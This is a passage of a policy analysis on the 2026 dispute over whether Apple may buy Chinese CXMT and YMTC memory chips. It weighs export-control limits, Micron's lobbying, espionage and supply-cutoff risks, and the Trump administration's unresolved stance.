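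The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they buy from it. It still matters to buyers, because a phone maker may have to give its supplier technical information. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that an American company needs a license before it shares product information with either Chinese maker. A company that buys a standard chip does not need to share any.

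Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, has said that "there isn't a lot of customization" in the memory Apple uses. That is plausible for DRAM but harder to believe for NAND. In 2022 Apple did painstaking engineering work with YMTC to make YMTC's flash chips meet Apple's specifications, according to *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said Apple was "playing with fire". Apple dropped the plan, and the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

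This history explains why Apple would ask permission to do something legal. Stanciuc writes that the company wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. Without one, Apple could spend months testing a chip and then be unable to discuss a fault with the supplier. Apple also depends on the administration's goodwill over tariffs, and Rubio, as secretary of state, is now one of the officials it has to persuade.

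### Apple's case

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and his colleagues proposed using CXMT and YMTC chips only in products sold outside the United States. They told Trump, Lutnick and Bessent that this would ease the shortage and could lower prices for Americans. According to an article that Senator Banks's office (2026) reposted, using Chinese chips in foreign devices would free Samsung, SK hynix and Micron chips for the rest of Apple's production. As an example of the prices shoppers faced, the article cites the MacBook Neo, which had risen from $599 to $699.

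A narrower option would allow Chinese chips only in devices sold in China. *Apple reportedly testing Chinese-made memory chips for iPhones, MacBooks amid global shortage* (Revell, 2026) describes Apple's reported tests of the chips in iPhones and MacBooks for that market. ChinaTalk favors this option, arguing that it would keep most of the benefit and limit the risks. HP and Acer have already gone further than Apple by shipping laptops with CXMT memory to customers outside the United States, according to The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China*.

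Apple also accuses Micron of price gouging, citing gross margins above 80 percent. It says Micron is investing too slowly and will give too much of its new capacity to AI customers. High margins are weak evidence of gouging during a shortage, but Micron's closure of its consumer brand partly supports the complaint about AI customers.

A fourth DRAM supplier would also give Apple back some of its bargaining power, a benefit it has less reason to advertise. For years Apple used its huge orders to push down memory makers' prices, but the AI boom took that power away. Having CXMT as an option would help Apple negotiate even if it never bought much from the company, and the advantage would outlast the shortage.

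It is less clear that Americans would save money. CXMT has raised its prices and sometimes charges more than its rivals. Apple has not promised to pass on any savings.

### The case from Congress

On 16 July Representatives John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, urged Lutnick not to authorize such purchases. They argue in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) that the leading Chinese memory makers are closely tied to the military, so that every American purchase would subsidize it. They expect state-subsidized chips to wreck the profits of Western makers, and buyers to end up depending on China. They recommend that the administration:

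1. tighten the Entity List restrictions on YMTC and speed up a formal review of whether to add CXMT;
2. prohibit Americans from buying memory from either company, or from any other company on the Entity List or the 1260H list, for AI systems, data centers, federal computers or critical infrastructure;
3. work with South Korea, Japan, the European Union and other partners to keep the two companies from using the shortage to enter allied supply chains.

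No ban covers private purchases, although the committee published the letter under a headline urging Lutnick to "hold firm" on a ban. The letter's three recommendations would not quite ban Apple's purchases either. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would restrict exports to it, and the second recommendation does not mention phones or laptops. If Lutnick adopted all three, Apple could probably still buy standard chips for iPhones sold in Shanghai, though few companies would want to test the limits of what was allowed.

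Seven senators from both parties went further on 29 July, asking Apple in *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC memory producers* (Senator Schumer's office, 2026) to keep Chinese memory out of all its products worldwide. They doubt that Apple would keep limiting the chips to products sold in China, since using an approved chip worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". Local interests may have influenced the senators, since four of the seven represent Idaho, New York or Indiana, where Micron and SK hynix are building plants.

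While CXMT is sold out, the weakest argument against letting American companies buy its chips is that each purchase subsidizes the Chinese military. If CXMT sells a chip to Apple for $52 instead of to a Chinese phone maker for $50, it gains $2. State-owned shareholders held more than 35 percent of CXMT before it went public, so its ties to the government are real. But The Standard described it in August as China's most valuable listed company, and it can raise money without Apple. Apple could instead give CXMT a reputation and experience meeting a very demanding customer's standards.

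*Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a CSIS assessment that Williams (2026) published on 19 November, presents the decision as a choice between companies' short-term needs and longer-term considerations. How much the long term should count depends on the danger, because chips that enable spying call for different precautions from chips that are priced too low.

### Could the chips spy on their users?

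Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that compromised chips could give an attacker lasting access to a system or leak its data, and that this might be hard to detect. No CXMT or YMTC chip is publicly known to have been altered for spying.

A DRAM chip would be hard to use for spying. It holds passwords and messages while the processor works on them, but it has no connection to the internet and can only respond to the processor's requests. To send data out, an attacker would also need a weakness in the processor or the software. Sabotage is easier to imagine, since a chip could be designed to corrupt data when it receives a certain pattern.

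Storage carries a different risk because an SSD's controller is a small computer that runs its own software. Hackers have hidden malicious code in hard drive controllers before. A company that buys complete SSDs from YMTC would have to trust that software. Apple would face much less risk because it uses its own controller and encrypts the data before it reaches the flash chips.

Using the chips only in devices sold in China would avoid most of this danger for Americans. It also makes sense to keep them out of government computers, power grids and AI data centers, where sabotage is unlikely but could do damage worth far more than the memory. The 2023 act will keep them out of federal purchases, but it won't stop a private electricity company from buying them.

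### Could Beijing cut off the supply?

China has cut off cheap but essential parts before. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers on several continents had to slow or stop production. China has also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended that ban, and the suspension was due to expire in November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

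The danger depends on how much a buyer relies on CXMT. A laptop maker that buys a tenth of its DRAM from CXMT could survive a cutoff, though during a shortage it would struggle to replace even that. If it buys half, Beijing can shut down its assembly lines by cutting off the supply. The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who thinks profits should not come at the expense of national security. A company deciding alone will tend to buy too many Chinese chips, since it gets the savings while the whole country bears part of the risk.

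Apple's China-only plan would add little to this danger, because Beijing can already hurt Apple's sales in China, and most iPhones are made there whatever memory they use. The Chinese memory makers' own plan is more worrying. *Apple is only the test* (Han, 2026) reports that they aim to sell to North American cloud companies, which buy far more memory than Apple needs for its phones in China.

### Would Chinese chips ruin Micron?

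People familiar with the talks told the Journal that Micron executives, including the chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had warned Lutnick and other officials against letting Chinese makers sell memory chips to American technology companies anywhere in the world. The executives said this could destroy the domestic industry, and they compared it to steel, where they said Chinese competition had helped do the same. In public, Micron has been milder, stressing that it supplies many industries and is investing heavily at home.

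CSIS says that all three memory makers oppose letting American companies buy Chinese chips. It cites no statement from Samsung or SK hynix, and the word "distort", which it attributes to the three companies, comes from SEMI's letter. SEMI wrote nothing about Chinese chips. The two Korean makers have the same commercial interest as Micron, but both run large memory fabs in China, so they have good reason not to campaign against a Chinese rival in public. Micron has less to lose in China because in 2023 Beijing told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its chips.

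Micron's lobbying makes most sense as preparation for the next glut. During a shortage, Micron can sell every chip it makes, whether or not Apple buys from CXMT. But in a glut, having a fourth supplier could help customers push prices lower, and CXMT could use state money to keep its fabs running at a loss. The seven senators note that state capital kept CXMT going through years of heavy losses, and that the company made a profit only once the shortage began.

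That alone doesn't prove unfair competition. All three established makers also lost money in 2023, and Micron receives American subsidies. The senators themselves point out that CXMT is not currently undercutting anyone. But memory makers do go bankrupt in busts, as Qimonda and Elpida did, and the United States has only one memory maker. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that Chinese overcapacity in simpler chips could drive other producers out of business. The warning covers many kinds of chips, not specifically memory, but memory makers are especially vulnerable to overcapacity.

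Using the chips only in phones sold in China would reduce this danger less than it would reduce the risk of spying. CXMT would get Apple's approval wherever the phones were sold, and other buyers would notice. In *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, Akhter (2026) argues that CXMT should be on the Entity List. He is a lawyer at Microsoft, a large buyer of memory, and discloses that interest.

Access to CXMT would help American buyers least during the shortage, because CXMT has no chips to spare. It would help them most during a glut, when Micron would be in the greatest danger. A permission that expired after two years and covered only devices sold in China would limit the harm, but it would also do very little for American shoppers.

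### What the administration has decided

As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have made a formal decision. According to AppleMagazine's account of a Reuters report, it had held off adding CXMT to the Entity List, along with more than 100 other Chinese companies that officials considered security risks. In July, a week after Representative Khanna and others began pressing for an answer, the administration was still publicly avoiding one. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) describes Trump as facing a choice between cheaper goods and domestic chip production.

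Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that month that the priority was to build capacity at home and that the government did not want to do business with "anyone that's on the entity list". Taken literally, his statement rules out YMTC, which is on the list, but not CXMT.

Lutnick was clearer on 14 August, when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the Trump administration is not in favor of that" and that he had told Apple so "plainly". Stanciuc points out that no existing rule lets Lutnick enforce this view on purchases of standard chips. But he could write one using the Commerce Department's separate power to prohibit dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, which it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. That power would be better suited to laptops sold in the United States than to iPhones assembled and sold in China.

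Rumors of a reversal began almost at once. Han's unnamed sources thought Washington might allow the purchases around a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping expected on 24 September. AppleInsider's *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026) cast doubt on a similar story, which it traced to an unreliable leaker. No approval seems to have followed. In October Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, called the shortage a serious crisis and said Apple was exploring every possible source (Kitson, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a "serious crisis"*).

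In November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. The main changes, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), concern exports of advanced chips and Chinese companies' access to them through foreign data centers, not purchases of Chinese memory. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, which gives Trump a reason to leave CXMT's status undecided and use it in bargaining.
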